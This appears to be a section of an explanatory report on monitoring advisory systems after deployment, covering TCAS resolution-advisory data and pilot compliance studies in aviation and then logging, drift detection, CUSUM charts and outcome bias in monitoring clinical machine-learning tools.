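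An aircraft's transponder includes resolution advisories (RAs) in its replies to ground radar, so this RA downlink can be collected without the airline's help. It covers only RAs, so a count of these messages would miss the Washington collision, in which the jet received only a traffic advisory. To find such an event, a monitoring system has to search the radar tracks for aircraft that came too close.

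Voice recordings are the best evidence of whether the crew noticed the advice, though a crew's silence, as at Washington, is weak evidence that it missed the advice. Recordings of the controller's frequency can also show when a crew reported an RA and whether the controller contradicted it.

### Automatic monitoring in Europe

*Final Report on Mode S Monitoring of ACAS* (Dean, 2002) summarises an early European effort to use RA messages. Between November 1996 and October 1997, French researchers collected 1,109 messages from 343 apparent events. After they discarded incorrect messages, some sent by aircraft and some created by the ground equipment, 303 events remained. The TCAS version then in service did not identify the other aircraft in its messages, and the researchers could identify it in only 210 cases. About two thirds of these involved an aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet from another.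 About two thirds of pilots followed the RA, and the average change of altitude was 428 feet.

The researchers also wanted to know whether crews had seen the other aircraft and whether each RA had been necessary. Pilots' and controllers' reports contain this information, but the researchers could match too few of them to the radar events. Dean concludes that the reports and the radar data complement each other.

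EUROCONTROL then added RA messages to its Automatic Safety Monitoring Tool, which already searched radar data continuously for aircraft that came too close. For each event, the tool saves flight plans and radar tracks from a few minutes before and after it. The tool classifies the event by aircraft, geometry, severity and airspace, and alerts investigators to events that meet their criteria. Because it searches for proximity as well as RAs, it can find events in which TCAS issued no RA. EUROCONTROL tested the tool on 24 hours of recordings before a technical trial at Gatwick in September 2001, and its control centre at Maastricht asked for the RA function for 2002.

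Radar messages can also reveal faults in the data TCAS receives. Dean describes 14 days of British recordings from 2000, covering 3,243 aircraft, in which some airborne aircraft reported that they were on the ground. TCAS gives no RA against such an aircraft, even one on a collision course. About 93% of the aircraft indicated that they reported altitude in steps of 25 feet, but a small proportion of these may have used steps of 100 feet. That mismatch distorts the calculation of vertical speed and has caused false RAs.

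The German air traffic control organisation, DFS, designed a portable receiver to check radio signals on 1030 MHz, which carries interrogations, and 1090 MHz, which carries replies. The receiver would measure how crowded the two frequencies were and test whether individual transponders and TCAS units followed the rules. DFS expected to have it working by the end of 2003.

### EUROCONTROL's radar study

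EUROCONTROL later used RA messages and radar tracks to examine pilots' responses on a much larger scale. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 12 months of recordings covering more than nine million flight hours in the dense traffic of western and central Europe. The first edition appeared in October 2020, so all the responses predate it.

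The recordings contain more than a million encounters in which two aircraft were near each other. At least one aircraft received an RA in 1,084 of them, and both did in 172 of those, making 1,256 first RAs. Of these, 1,176 lasted at least 8 seconds, the minimum in the IATA guidance for judging a response. The analysts could not judge responses to the 144 that were instructions to monitor vertical speed, because the message does not include the permitted speed. That left 1,032 responses to assess.

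A crude rate follows directly:

9,000,000 flight hours ÷ 1,256 first RAs ≈ 7,200 flight hours per RA

This rate depends heavily on filtering. Before counting, the analysts removed messages that were corrupted, inconsistent or present in only one radar update. They probably removed some real but very short RAs. Only 80 of the 1,256 RAs (6%) lasted less than 8 seconds, whereas EVAIR classed 38% of its radar-detected RAs in 2012 as short. If the filter had removed 38% of all real RAs, the true rate would be about one per 4,400 hours. Without any filter, false events would inflate the rate. If they made up 83% of the total, as in EVAIR's data for that year, the same airspace would seem to have one RA per 1,200 hours.

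The UK trial's rate of one per 108 hours is about 66 times the European figure, a gap far too large for chance alone to explain, even with only four RAs. The trial used prototype software on short flights, which averaged 1.1 hours and so spent much of their time near airports. Neither figure is a general rate for TCAS.

### Two rules for judging a response

The study's Method A follows the IATA guidance strictly. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed threshold 8 seconds after a resolution advisory begins, and again at 12 and 16 seconds if the advisory is still active. A climb advisory requires 1,500 feet per minute with a tolerance of 300, so the aircraft must climb at 1,200 feet per minute or more.

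A crew can respond exactly as the designers assumed and still fail. The standard response allows 5 seconds to react, which leaves 3 seconds for the manoeuvre. At 0.25 g, vertical speed changes by about 483 feet per minute each second, or 1,448 feet per minute in 3 seconds. An aircraft already descending when it receives a climb advisory may need much longer.

Rule B, the study's Method B, gives credit for this. It first calculates the speed that the aircraft could have reached after t seconds. For a climb advisory, with v₀ as the vertical speed when the RA began:

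achievable speed = v₀ + 483 × (t − 5) − 300

The crew passes if the aircraft's vertical speed exceeds either this speed or 1,200 feet per minute, whichever is lower, and it climbs no faster than 2,200 feet per minute. For an aircraft starting in level flight, the target at 8 seconds is 1,148 feet per minute, almost the same as under rule A. For one starting in a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, the target at 8 seconds is −352, so the crew can pass while the aircraft is still descending slowly. By 12 seconds, the same crew must reach 1,200 feet per minute.

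Rule B also separates weak responses from no response. A weak response changes the vertical speed by more than 300 feet per minute in the right direction but misses the target. A change of 300 feet per minute or less in either direction counts as no response, because radar data is too noisy to show smaller changes. An opposite response changes the vertical speed by more than 300 feet per minute in the wrong direction.

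That last condition matters a lot for level-off advisories. Among the level-off RAs classed as opposite under rule A, a typical aircraft was climbing at more than 2,100 feet per minute when the RA came. An aircraft that began at 2,100 feet per minute and made a perfect standard response would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after 8 seconds. That can count as an opposite response under rule A because the aircraft is still climbing, but any rate below about 950 feet per minute is acceptable under rule B.

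### How crews responded

The table gives results 8 seconds after the first RA:

| Type of RA | Number | Followed, rule A | Opposite, rule A | Followed, rule B | Weak, rule B | Opposite, rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 353 | 42% | 41% | 65% | 24% | under 1% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 406 | 44% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 0% |
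| All | 1,029 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 31% | 1% |

The rule A totals also include three RAs to maintain vertical speed, all of which the crews followed. Michalski and Drozdowski give an overall figure of 55.0% for rule B, but its total of 894 appears to include only level-off RAs that lasted 16 seconds. Their breakdown by vertical speed covers all 1,029 level-off RAs and gives 54.5%, so the omission makes little difference to the percentage.

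Rule A classifies a third of crews as flying in the opposite direction to the RA. Of those 348 cases, 315 were level-off RAs. Rule B reduces the total to 10. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeated the 34% figure from the study's first edition, before EUROCONTROL published rule B. Michalski and Drozdowski now think that rule A may overcount opposite responses, and they want onboard data to settle the question.

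Rule B may count too many crews as following the advice, because a crew told to level off is often approaching its assigned altitude and about to level off anyway. The aircraft's vertical speed then falls by the required amount whether or not the crew reacted to TCAS. Pilots are widely thought to delay their response until they reach the assigned altitude, which would look much the same on radar.

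Compliance with climb and descend RAs was poor under both rules. Under rule A, compliance with climb RAs was 21% among those still active at 12 seconds and 14% at 16 seconds, so the failures were not explained by crews needing more time. The RAs that crews followed also did not end sooner and drop out of the count. Under rule B, 36% of the climb RAs that crews were following at 8 seconds had ended by 12 seconds, compared with 37% of those with no response.

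Crews in level flight responded worst. Under rule B, only 2 of 38 followed an RA to climb or descend, and 24 made no detectable response. Compliance was also poor when TCAS changed its advice during an encounter, even though such a change can mean that the first manoeuvre is not working. Under rule A, crews followed only 9 of the 29 second RAs that called for a climb or descent.

The radar results also help to explain the 2017 survey, in which pilots did not follow an estimated 11% of RAs. Under rule B, crews did not respond to 10% of RAs or did the opposite, and they responded weakly to another 31%. Pilots who responded weakly probably remember following the advice, which would bring the survey figure close to 10%. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two studies cover different events. Weak responses may also explain why the FAA's compliance figures, 65% for climb and 70% for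 descend, are so much higher than the European ones. If weak responses count as compliance, the European figures rise to 71% and 69%.

In the survey, low height was the strongest predictor of not following an RA, and pilots often said they had seen the other aircraft. In the radar data, under rule A, 6 of 11 crews below 3,000 feet moved in the opposite direction to a climb RA. Above 29,000 feet, only 2 of 28 did so, but 20 responded too weakly. Sight of the other aircraft is a less likely explanation at that height, and training in how firmly to fly the manoeuvre may help more.

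Airline crews followed RAs most often, at 59% under rule B, compared with 51% for cargo operators, 41% for military and other flights, and 40% for business aircraft. The cargo group had only 35 RAs and the military group 46. The study found no clear difference between aircraft registered in Europe and elsewhere.

Uncertain timing limits the accuracy of all these percentages. The tracking software updated every 4 seconds and the RA messages carried no timestamp, so an RA could have begun up to 4 seconds before it appeared in the data. At 0.25 g, an aircraft's vertical speed can change by 1,900 feet per minute in that time, more than a level aircraft needs to follow a climb RA. Crews may therefore have had more time to respond than the data show, while lag in the tracking software makes their manoeuvres appear later than they were. The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell from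 the radar data alone.

### Vertical separation after the response

Michalski and Drozdowski also measured the vertical miss distance, the height difference between the two aircraft at their closest approach. They used only encounters with a single RA in which the aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The results under rule B, with the number of cases in brackets, were:

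| Response | Average after a climb RA | Average after a descend RA |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 625 feet (2) | 393 feet (5) |
| Weak | no cases | 336 feet (3) |
| No response | 297 feet (17) | 250 feet (9) |
| Opposite | 129 feet (1) | 69 feet (1) |

The order is as expected, but the study overstates this evidence when it says the data confirm a safety benefit. Only seven crews in the table followed their advisory. The sample also excludes any encounter in which a good response produced more than 1,000 feet of separation, and nobody knows how far apart these aircraft would have passed without an RA. More strikingly, crews made no detectable response to 17 of the 20 climb RAs in these close encounters. In one of these encounters, the aircraft passed 24 feet apart vertically.

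Miss distances can be misleading for level-off RAs. Among aircraft told to stop climbing, those that rule A classed as opposite passed 872 feet from the other aircraft on average, compared with 615 feet for those that followed. Most of the apparently opposite cases were late responses. In one, the crew levelled off more than 20 seconds after the RA and still passed 952 feet from the other aircraft, close to the normal 1,000. In such cases, the miss distance depends mainly on the altitude the controller had assigned.

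### Finding TCAS units that are switched off

Transponders also report whether TCAS is working and which mode the crew has selected. Michalski and Drozdowski checked these reports for 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. TCAS was off, faulty or not installed on 1,715 flights (1.4%), and on 696 (0.6%) it was in the mode that gives only traffic advisories. They ignored periods of less than 5 minutes. For the traffic-advisory mode, they also ignored periods below 10,000 feet, where pilots may select it briefly to avoid unwanted RAs during parallel approaches.

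Crews may not notice that TCAS is in the wrong mode, because the display still shows the surrounding traffic. Observing the same aircraft on different days helps to separate crew mistakes from technical faults. Of the 414 aircraft seen in traffic-advisory mode, 291 were in it on only one day, which suggests that the crew selected it by mistake. Three were in it on 10 days, which points to a technical problem. Another 14 aircraft reported on all 14 days that their TCAS was not working, although the rules in most of Europe allow an aircraft to fly in that state for at most 10 days.

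A count of RAs would make such a case look like safe flying, since an aircraft with no working TCAS receives no RAs.

### Normal traffic in the US data

The FAA began building its own monitoring network in 2008, with 21 planned sites in 18 busy areas around airports. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) analysed 36,689 RA encounters from Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Southern California and Dallas in 2008 and 2009, mainly to find out how many came from normal, permitted traffic.

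In the United States, controllers may allow an airliner to pass 500 feet above or below an aircraft whose pilot is navigating by sight. TCAS, however, can issue a resolution advisory (RA) if it predicts a vertical gap of less than 600 feet. Two aircraft can therefore trigger an RA while flying level at their correct altitudes. Encounters between level aircraft about 500 feet apart vertically made up 51% of the total. With other geometries included, 500-foot spacing accounted for 66%, and aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart accounted for another 7%.

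About three quarters of these RAs may therefore be nuisance alerts under ICAO's criterion, which is that there was no risk of collision. Olszta and Olson inferred the planned spacing from the distance at which the aircraft passed. In a few cases, the pilot's response to the RA may have created that distance, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

In roughly 80% to 85% of the encounters where RAs were linked to normal spacing, pilots only had to reduce their vertical speed or avoid changing it. The designers of TCAS intended this. If one of two aircraft 500 feet apart suddenly climbs, there is little time for a warning, so the RA serves as a reminder to the crew not to move towards the other aircraft. Removing these RAs would reduce nuisance alerts but also take away that protection.

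The total number of resolution advisories is a poor measure of danger in incident monitoring. It could rise simply because more light aircraft are flying near an airport.

### Receivers outside official control

Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up RA messages, because transponders send them by unencrypted radio. The OpenSky Network collects such signals from receivers run by volunteers and institutions around the world. In *OpenSky Report 2019*, Schäfer, Olive and colleagues (2019) searched about 250 billion messages from 126,700 aircraft, recorded over two weeks in May 2019, and found 147 situations with an active RA.

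Aircraft broadcast their ADS-B positions continuously, whereas a transponder sends its RA data in reply to a radar. The receivers do not pick up the radar's interrogation, so the researchers had to write software that recognises an RA message from its contents. In 106 of the 147 situations, the aircraft also broadcast its position, so the researchers could reconstruct the encounter.

OpenSky's main weakness is coverage. A receiver needs a clear line of sight to an aircraft, so it can miss distant low-flying traffic. OpenSky located 15 RAs over Europe in the two weeks, while EUROCONTROL counted 1,084 encounters in a year, or about 42 every two weeks, over only part of the continent. The two studies used different filters, and some of OpenSky's RAs had no known position, but the comparison suggests that OpenSky's receivers missed many events. Its data are more useful for independently checking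 individual events than for estimating rates.

### Who may see the recordings

Airlines hold the most precise data on their own crews, but outside researchers can rarely get it. Michalski and Drozdowski had to rely on radar because of logistical, commercial and legal obstacles. They report results by type of operation and aircraft family, and don't name any airline. They urge operators to monitor their own crews and tell those crews how they performed.

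The US programme removes identities early. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which processes the data, deletes the aircraft's transponder address and the day of the month to protect pilots, controllers and aircraft owners. EUROCONTROL found aircraft with persistent faults by recognising the same address from one day to the next, which would be impossible in the US database. The deletions also make it hard for an airline to match an event to a crew's report.

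Pilots need protection from blame even though radar records their response, because the crew may be the only people who know the reason for it, and fear of blame would discourage them from explaining. Discipline could also be unfair, depending on which of the two compliance rules an airline used. Under rule A, it could punish a pilot who had levelled off exactly as the designers assumed.

The airline could let only one trusted person link an event to its crew. That person could ask the crew what happened and pass their explanation to the safety department without naming them. The department would then have both the recording and the reason for the crew's response.

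Deleting identities from an official database gives pilots only limited protection. OpenSky stores the same kind of messages with the transponder address and the time, and its public register covers almost 499,000 aircraft. An outsider can use these records to identify the aircraft and often its operator, and the operator knows who was on duty. Pilots therefore also need rules on how their employer and the authorities may use the data.

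## Logs and outcome data from machine-learned advisory systems

Medical models have no equivalent of the RA downlink, so if a model misses a patient, reviewers depend on whatever the vendor and the hospital chose to log.

### What a log must contain

In an invented case, a model scores each patient on a ward every four hours. At 01:00 it logs a risk score of 0.31 for one patient, below the alert threshold of 0.35, and the patient collapses at 04:10 without any alert. The patient's record contains a raised lactate result, a sign of poor circulation, timed at 00:50, but the laboratory did not release it until 01:20, so the model did not have it at 01:00. A reviewer who later enters the whole record into the model gets a score of 0.42 and wrongly concludes that the alerting software failed. The reviewer can discover the mistake only if the log holds the input values as they stood at 01:00.

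The threshold's history also matters. If the hospital had raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 a month earlier to reduce alerts, the same score would have produced an alert before the change. The remedy would then be to reconsider the threshold or score patients more often, rather than retrain the model.

| Field | What a reviewer learns from it | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Input values, or a reference to a stored image | What the model had to work with at that moment | Hospital, sometimes also the vendor |
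| Model and software version | Whether an update came before the incident | Vendor |
| Threshold and its past values | Whether a different setting would have given an alert | Whoever sets it |
| Output, such as a score or a marked region | What the model calculated | Vendor |
| What the screen showed, where and when | Whether the user could have seen the advice | Hospital |
| The user's action and its time | Whether the advice changed anything | Hospital |
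| Later outcome | Whether the danger was real | Hospital, or another hospital that treated the patient |

The last three fields are the most likely to be missing. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) describe a basic monitor that captures a model's inputs and predictions and looks for deviations from expected behaviour. Such a monitor can show that an alert existed, but not that it reached a screen or that anyone acted on it. They also note that the true outcome is often unavailable while the system is running.

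A log also has to include the scores that produced no alert. Without them, nobody can investigate a missed alert or count exposure. Operators of AI systems rarely record exposure, according to Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.

Version numbers need particular care because updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had received software updates. It adds that update records are incompletely linked to adverse event records.

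### Logs split between vendor and hospital

In April and May 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers and divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people.

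One barrier to monitoring is fragmented logging, in which each part of a system keeps its own records. In a hospital, the system's score may be in the vendor's log, the delivery of the alert in a messaging system's log, and the nurse's response in the patient record. Even the order of events can then be uncertain. If the vendor's clock is four minutes fast and a nurse called a doctor two minutes after an alert, the combined records will show the call coming first, and the alert will seem to have played no part in it.

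Privacy law makes the logs harder to combine. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google, proposes that developers track drift and system stability while the organisations using a product track its safety in clinical work. It acknowledges that separate data stores may limit this.

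A vendor cannot calculate how many deteriorating patients its model missed if it has every score but no outcomes. The hospital has the outcomes, but if it receives only the alerts, it cannot tell whether a missed patient scored just below the threshold or close to zero. A purchase contract could give the hospital every score, with the model version and threshold used, and let the vendor receive outcomes under a case number instead of a name.

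Rao and colleagues report what practitioners find difficult and do not test any monitoring method. They focus mainly on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of AI. Comments on how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that research has neglected the subject.

### What to calculate from the log

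Changes in the inputs are the earliest warning, because they need no outcomes. A hospital can compare this month's ages, blood values and missing results with those from before deployment. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate three kinds of drift:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, but the same inputs still carry the same risk. The ward may start to admit older patients.
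- **Label shift:** the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. Flu does this every winter.
- **Concept drift:** the inputs keep the same distribution, but their relationship to the outcome changes. A new treatment can have this effect.

Comparing current inputs with earlier ones will detect covariate shift and may detect label shift, but it cannot detect pure concept drift, which leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

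The alert rate is also easy to calculate but can be just as uninformative. When the invented deterioration model from the first section is used on a ward where half as many patients deteriorate, the share of correct alerts nearly halves, but the alert rate only falls from 11.4% of patients to 10.7%. A sudden rise or fall in the alert rate is still worth investigating, since a broken data feed or a changed threshold can cause one.

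The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss or do not act on. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that users accept fewer alerts as notifications accumulate. But users can also be correct to override most alerts. If 980 of 1,140 alerts are false, a nurse who judges every alert perfectly will override 86%.

Suppose staff at two hospitals each override 912 of 1,140 alerts, or 80%. Staff at the first dismiss 900 false alerts and 12 correct ones, while staff at the second dismiss 780 false alerts and 132 correct ones, so most of the second hospital's patients in trouble get no response. The override rate is useful only when the hospital calculates it separately for correct and false alerts, which requires outcome data or expert review. A falling rate is no better as a sign of safety, because clinicians may be accepting wrong advice. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, also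 cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

Clinicians can measure a model's agreement with experts within days by judging a sample of cases. Calibration and accuracy take longer to measure because they depend on outcomes. A model is well calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies. For example, among 500 patients with a score of 10%, about 50 should deteriorate. If 80 do, the model underestimates their risk, even if it still ranks patients in the right order. Accuracy measures, such as sensitivity, show how the model performs at the threshold in use.

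### A cumulative sum chart, step by step

Monthly figures for any of these measures vary by chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations in the harmful direction, so a persistent change stands out from isolated bad months.

Suppose a hospital checks its head-CT tool each time radiologists have confirmed 10 more haemorrhages. The tool normally misses 2 in 10, and the hospital wants to know quickly if that rises to 4 in 10. It sets a reference value k halfway between the two, at 3. After each group it updates a running total S, where x is the number of haemorrhages missed in that group:

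new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − k)

The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results does not hide a later decline. The hospital raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, here 5. In this example the tool gets worse after the fifth group:

| Group | Missed (x) | x − 3 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
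| 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 5: alarm |

None of the last four groups is conclusive alone, because a tool that still misses 20% of haemorrhages on average will miss 5 or more in about one group in 30. Together, though, the four groups contain 17 misses in 40 haemorrhages.

With a limit of 3, the alarm would have come two groups earlier. A lower limit also produces more false alarms. If cases are independent, the long-run averages are:

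| Limit | Groups between false alarms | Groups needed to detect a rise to 4 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 214 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 620 | 5.3 |

A hospital could instead ignore the running total and raise an alarm whenever a single group contains 6 or more misses. That rule gives a false alarm about every 157 groups and takes about 6 groups to detect the change. The chart with a limit of 4 gives fewer false alarms and detects the change sooner.

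The right limit depends on how many charts the hospital runs. If it treats 10 haemorrhages a month and has only this chart, a limit of 3 means a false alarm about once in six years, which is easy to tolerate. If it has 100 similar charts for different tools and patient groups, the same limit produces about 1.4 false alarms a month. Raising the limit to 5 reduces false alarms to about one every six months, but each real decline continues for two more months before anyone is alerted. Any delay in confirming outcomes adds to this time.

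### Should monitoring follow formal statistical tests?

Dolin and colleagues argue for statistically valid monitoring of AI healthcare tools after deployment. They call a method statistically valid if its error rates, including the rates of false alarms and missed changes, are known under stated assumptions. They describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure covers only plans, so it does not show how many hospitals monitor the tools they have bought.

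Their proposal has two main stages. The first tests whether the data have changed since before deployment. If they have, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital chooses in advance according to what would matter clinically:

- No unacceptable decline: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ
- Unacceptable decline: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, and M₁ is its performance now. If the second test finds a decline, the hospital looks for the patient groups most affected and collects confirmed outcomes, or labels, from those groups to recalibrate the model.

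Labels are expensive, so the paper calls for methods that need few of them, such as active learning, which selects the cases whose labels would be most informative. When many charts run at once, it recommends procedures that control the overall share of false alarms. It presents much of this as an open research problem.

The first stage is the weaker part of the proposal. It tests whether two sets of data come from exactly the same distribution, which is almost never true of two periods in a hospital. Suppose patients' average age rises from 64.0 to 64.5 years, with a standard deviation of 15. This change hardly affects anyone's care. With 200 patients in each period, it could easily be due to chance, but with 20,000 in each, it is 3.3 standard errors and highly significant. A large hospital would therefore detect shifts all the time.

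The first stage can also miss a dangerous change. Detecting concept drift requires labels, so a hospital that collects labels only after its inputs change will miss drift that occurs while the inputs stay the same. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their test for changed inputs assumes a stable relationship between inputs and outcomes, and that this assumption is usually impossible to verify without a separate test.

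The stated error rates also depend on independent data. A model that scores each patient every four hours produces 180 closely related scores for someone who stays a month. Pan and colleagues warn that dependence in streaming data undermines methods that treat observations as interchangeable. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a month on a stable model, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential methods such as CUSUM can correct for repeated checks, but they correct for dependence only if the analyst accounts for it.

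Small hospitals have difficulty collecting enough cases to detect a fall in sensitivity. A one-sided test comparing two periods needs about 230 deteriorating patients from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If 2% of patients deteriorate, each period must include about 11,500 patients.

The second stage is worth adopting despite these problems, because to choose τ a hospital must decide, before it sees the results, how much decline it will accept. The first stage would work better as a reason to investigate than as a condition for collecting labels. If the hospital collected labels for a small random sample of cases every month, regardless of the first stage's result, it would have some chance of finding concept drift.

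### How good advice lowers its own measured accuracy

Even a perfect test gives the wrong answer if the outcomes are misleading, and a useful model makes its own outcomes misleading. The invented model alerts staff to 160 of the 200 patients who would otherwise deteriorate, a true sensitivity of 80%. Suppose treatment then prevents deterioration in half of the 160. The hospital's records show 120 deteriorations, 80 of them with an alert:

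80 ÷ 120 = 67%

The 80 patients whom the alerts saved now count as false alerts. In general, if s is the true sensitivity and e is the share of alerted cases that treatment averts:

measured sensitivity = s(1 − e) ÷ (1 − s·e)

For the invented model with 1,140 alerts, the effect is as follows:

| Alerted cases averted | Measured sensitivity | Alerts that appear correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 14.0% |
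| 25% | 75% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 67% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 50% | 3.5% |

The more effectively staff respond to alerts, the lower the model's measured sensitivity. If they later tire of alerts and stop responding, measured sensitivity rises back to 80%, and a monitoring chart shows an improvement while more patients deteriorate. Retraining on records from the period when staff responded makes the model worse, because the new version learns from 80 patients who were in danger but were recorded as stable.

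The effect also makes reports of drift harder to interpret. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used nationally at the US Veterans Health Administration whose share of correct alerts fell over time while false positives increased. They treat this as drift, and it may well be, but successful treatment would produce the same two changes. A hospital that saw these changes would need to know how its staff had responded to the alerts before it could attribute them to the model.

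Standard advice on monitoring can fail to account for outcomes that staff prevent. For example, Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, recommends recording discrepancies between a model's predictions and actual clinical outcomes. A simple version of that rule would count every predicted deterioration that staff prevent as a discrepancy.

Some outcomes make the model look better than it is instead. Suppose the hospital counts any transfer to intensive care as a deterioration, and alerts lead staff to transfer 100 patients who would have remained stable. If treatment prevents no deteriorations, the records show 300 deteriorations, 260 of them with an alert, and sensitivity appears to be 87%. Both effects are smaller for the head-CT tool, because later treatment does not remove the haemorrhage from the original scan.

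### Silent running, expert review and withheld alerts

In silent running, the model scores real patients but staff do not see the results. Outcomes occur as they would without the model, so its true sensitivity of 80% can be measured directly. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues list silent trials among the steps that may precede a product's release.

Running the model silently before launch takes away no existing alerts, but it raises an ethical question if someone can see a very high score for a patient whom nobody is treating. The hospital should decide beforehand whether a clinician will review extreme scores during the trial. If so, it must analyse those patients separately, because the model is no longer silent for them. After launch, switching the alerts off would remove a protection that staff may have come to rely on.

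A hospital can also run a new version silently while the old one continues to give alerts, but treatment prompted by those alerts distorts the comparison. Suppose the new version detects the same 160 patients as the old one and 20 of the 40 it missed, a true sensitivity of 90%. If treatment prompted by the old version averts 80 deteriorations, 120 still occur, and the new version appears to detect 100 of them, or 83%. Helsedirektoratet recommends checking new versions on a fixed set of test data, which avoids this distortion but will not show whether the ward's patients have changed.

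Expert review corrects the figures without withholding advice from anyone. In the example, 1,060 patients had an alert and then remained stable. The alerts were false for 980 of them, and treatment saved the other 80. If clinicians review a random quarter of the 1,060, or 265, they should find about 20 who were in real danger. Multiplying by four restores the missing 80 and brings sensitivity back to 160 out of 200.

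The reviewers should see the record only up to the time of the alert, since they could conclude from a good outcome that the patient had never been in danger. If they wrongly judge even 5% of the 980 false alerts to be real, estimated sensitivity rises to 84%.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin report on 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics that used a large language model to advise clinicians. Reviewers examined 1,469 consultations and judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%). More than half of those recommendations (67) appeared in the final documentation, which an override rate for all advice would not have shown. The reviewers also found 118 consultations in which an existing risk had been fully mitigated. A register of harmful advice alone would have omitted these cases.

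Withholding alerts at random and comparing outcomes gives the most direct measurement, but it is also the hardest method to justify. Withholding 5% of the invented model's 1,140 alerts would affect 57 patients, 8 of whom would deteriorate. If treatment prompted by an alert averts half of such cases, about four patients would suffer a deterioration that staff could have prevented. The hospital would estimate the share of correct alerts as 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7% to 25%.

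Withholding alerts is therefore hard to defend once there is good evidence that they help, but easier while their benefit is unknown, provided that an ethics committee approves the study and there are clear rules for stopping it. A later trial in Kenya, also reported by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, assigned groups to receive the intervention or not, instead of withholding individual pieces of advice. Among 9,691 patients, it found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the intervention. Many reviewers who had read the advice would have expected it to have some effect, which is a reason to run such trials before a system becomes part of routine care.

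### Comparing hospitals through Assess-AI

A single hospital whose results decline may not know whether the cause is local or in the product. In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that collects results from imaging AI in ordinary use, along with patient demographics, examination details and information from the radiologist's report. It also monitors imaging equipment, protocols and software versions.

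The registry's main measure is concordance, the rate at which the AI result agrees with the radiologist's report. Each site can compare its rate with a national benchmark and with similar facilities. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI* page lists region, facility type, trauma level and urban or rural location as the matching characteristics.

Comparing concordance across hospitals that use the same tool can narrow down the cause of a problem. If concordance falls at one hospital in the week it installs a new scanner, but doesn't change elsewhere, the scanner or its settings are the likely cause. If it falls at every site that has installed a new software version, the vendor should investigate first. A hospital that has only its own log cannot see either pattern.

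Concordance, like overall accuracy, can be misleading when haemorrhages are rare, because a tool that never flags anything will still match the radiologist's report on most scans. A site therefore needs separate figures for scans that only the AI flagged and scans on which only the radiologist reported a finding. Those figures still do not show who was right. A radiologist who sees the flag before writing the report may also be influenced by it, which raises concordance without improving the tool. An independent second reading of a random sample, by someone who has not seen the AI result, would help with both problems.

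In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which gives guidance on monitoring, implementation and governance, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*.

### EASA's proposals for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. In a summary for aviation authorities, EASA lists performance monitoring and configuration control (control over which version is in use) among the elements of AI assurance.

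Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal would initially prohibit safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. This makes monitoring much easier, because an investigator can compare a fixed model's performance from month to month and run the exact model that gave the advice. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system is no longer valid once the model changes. If a system kept learning, its model could change between the advice and the investigation.

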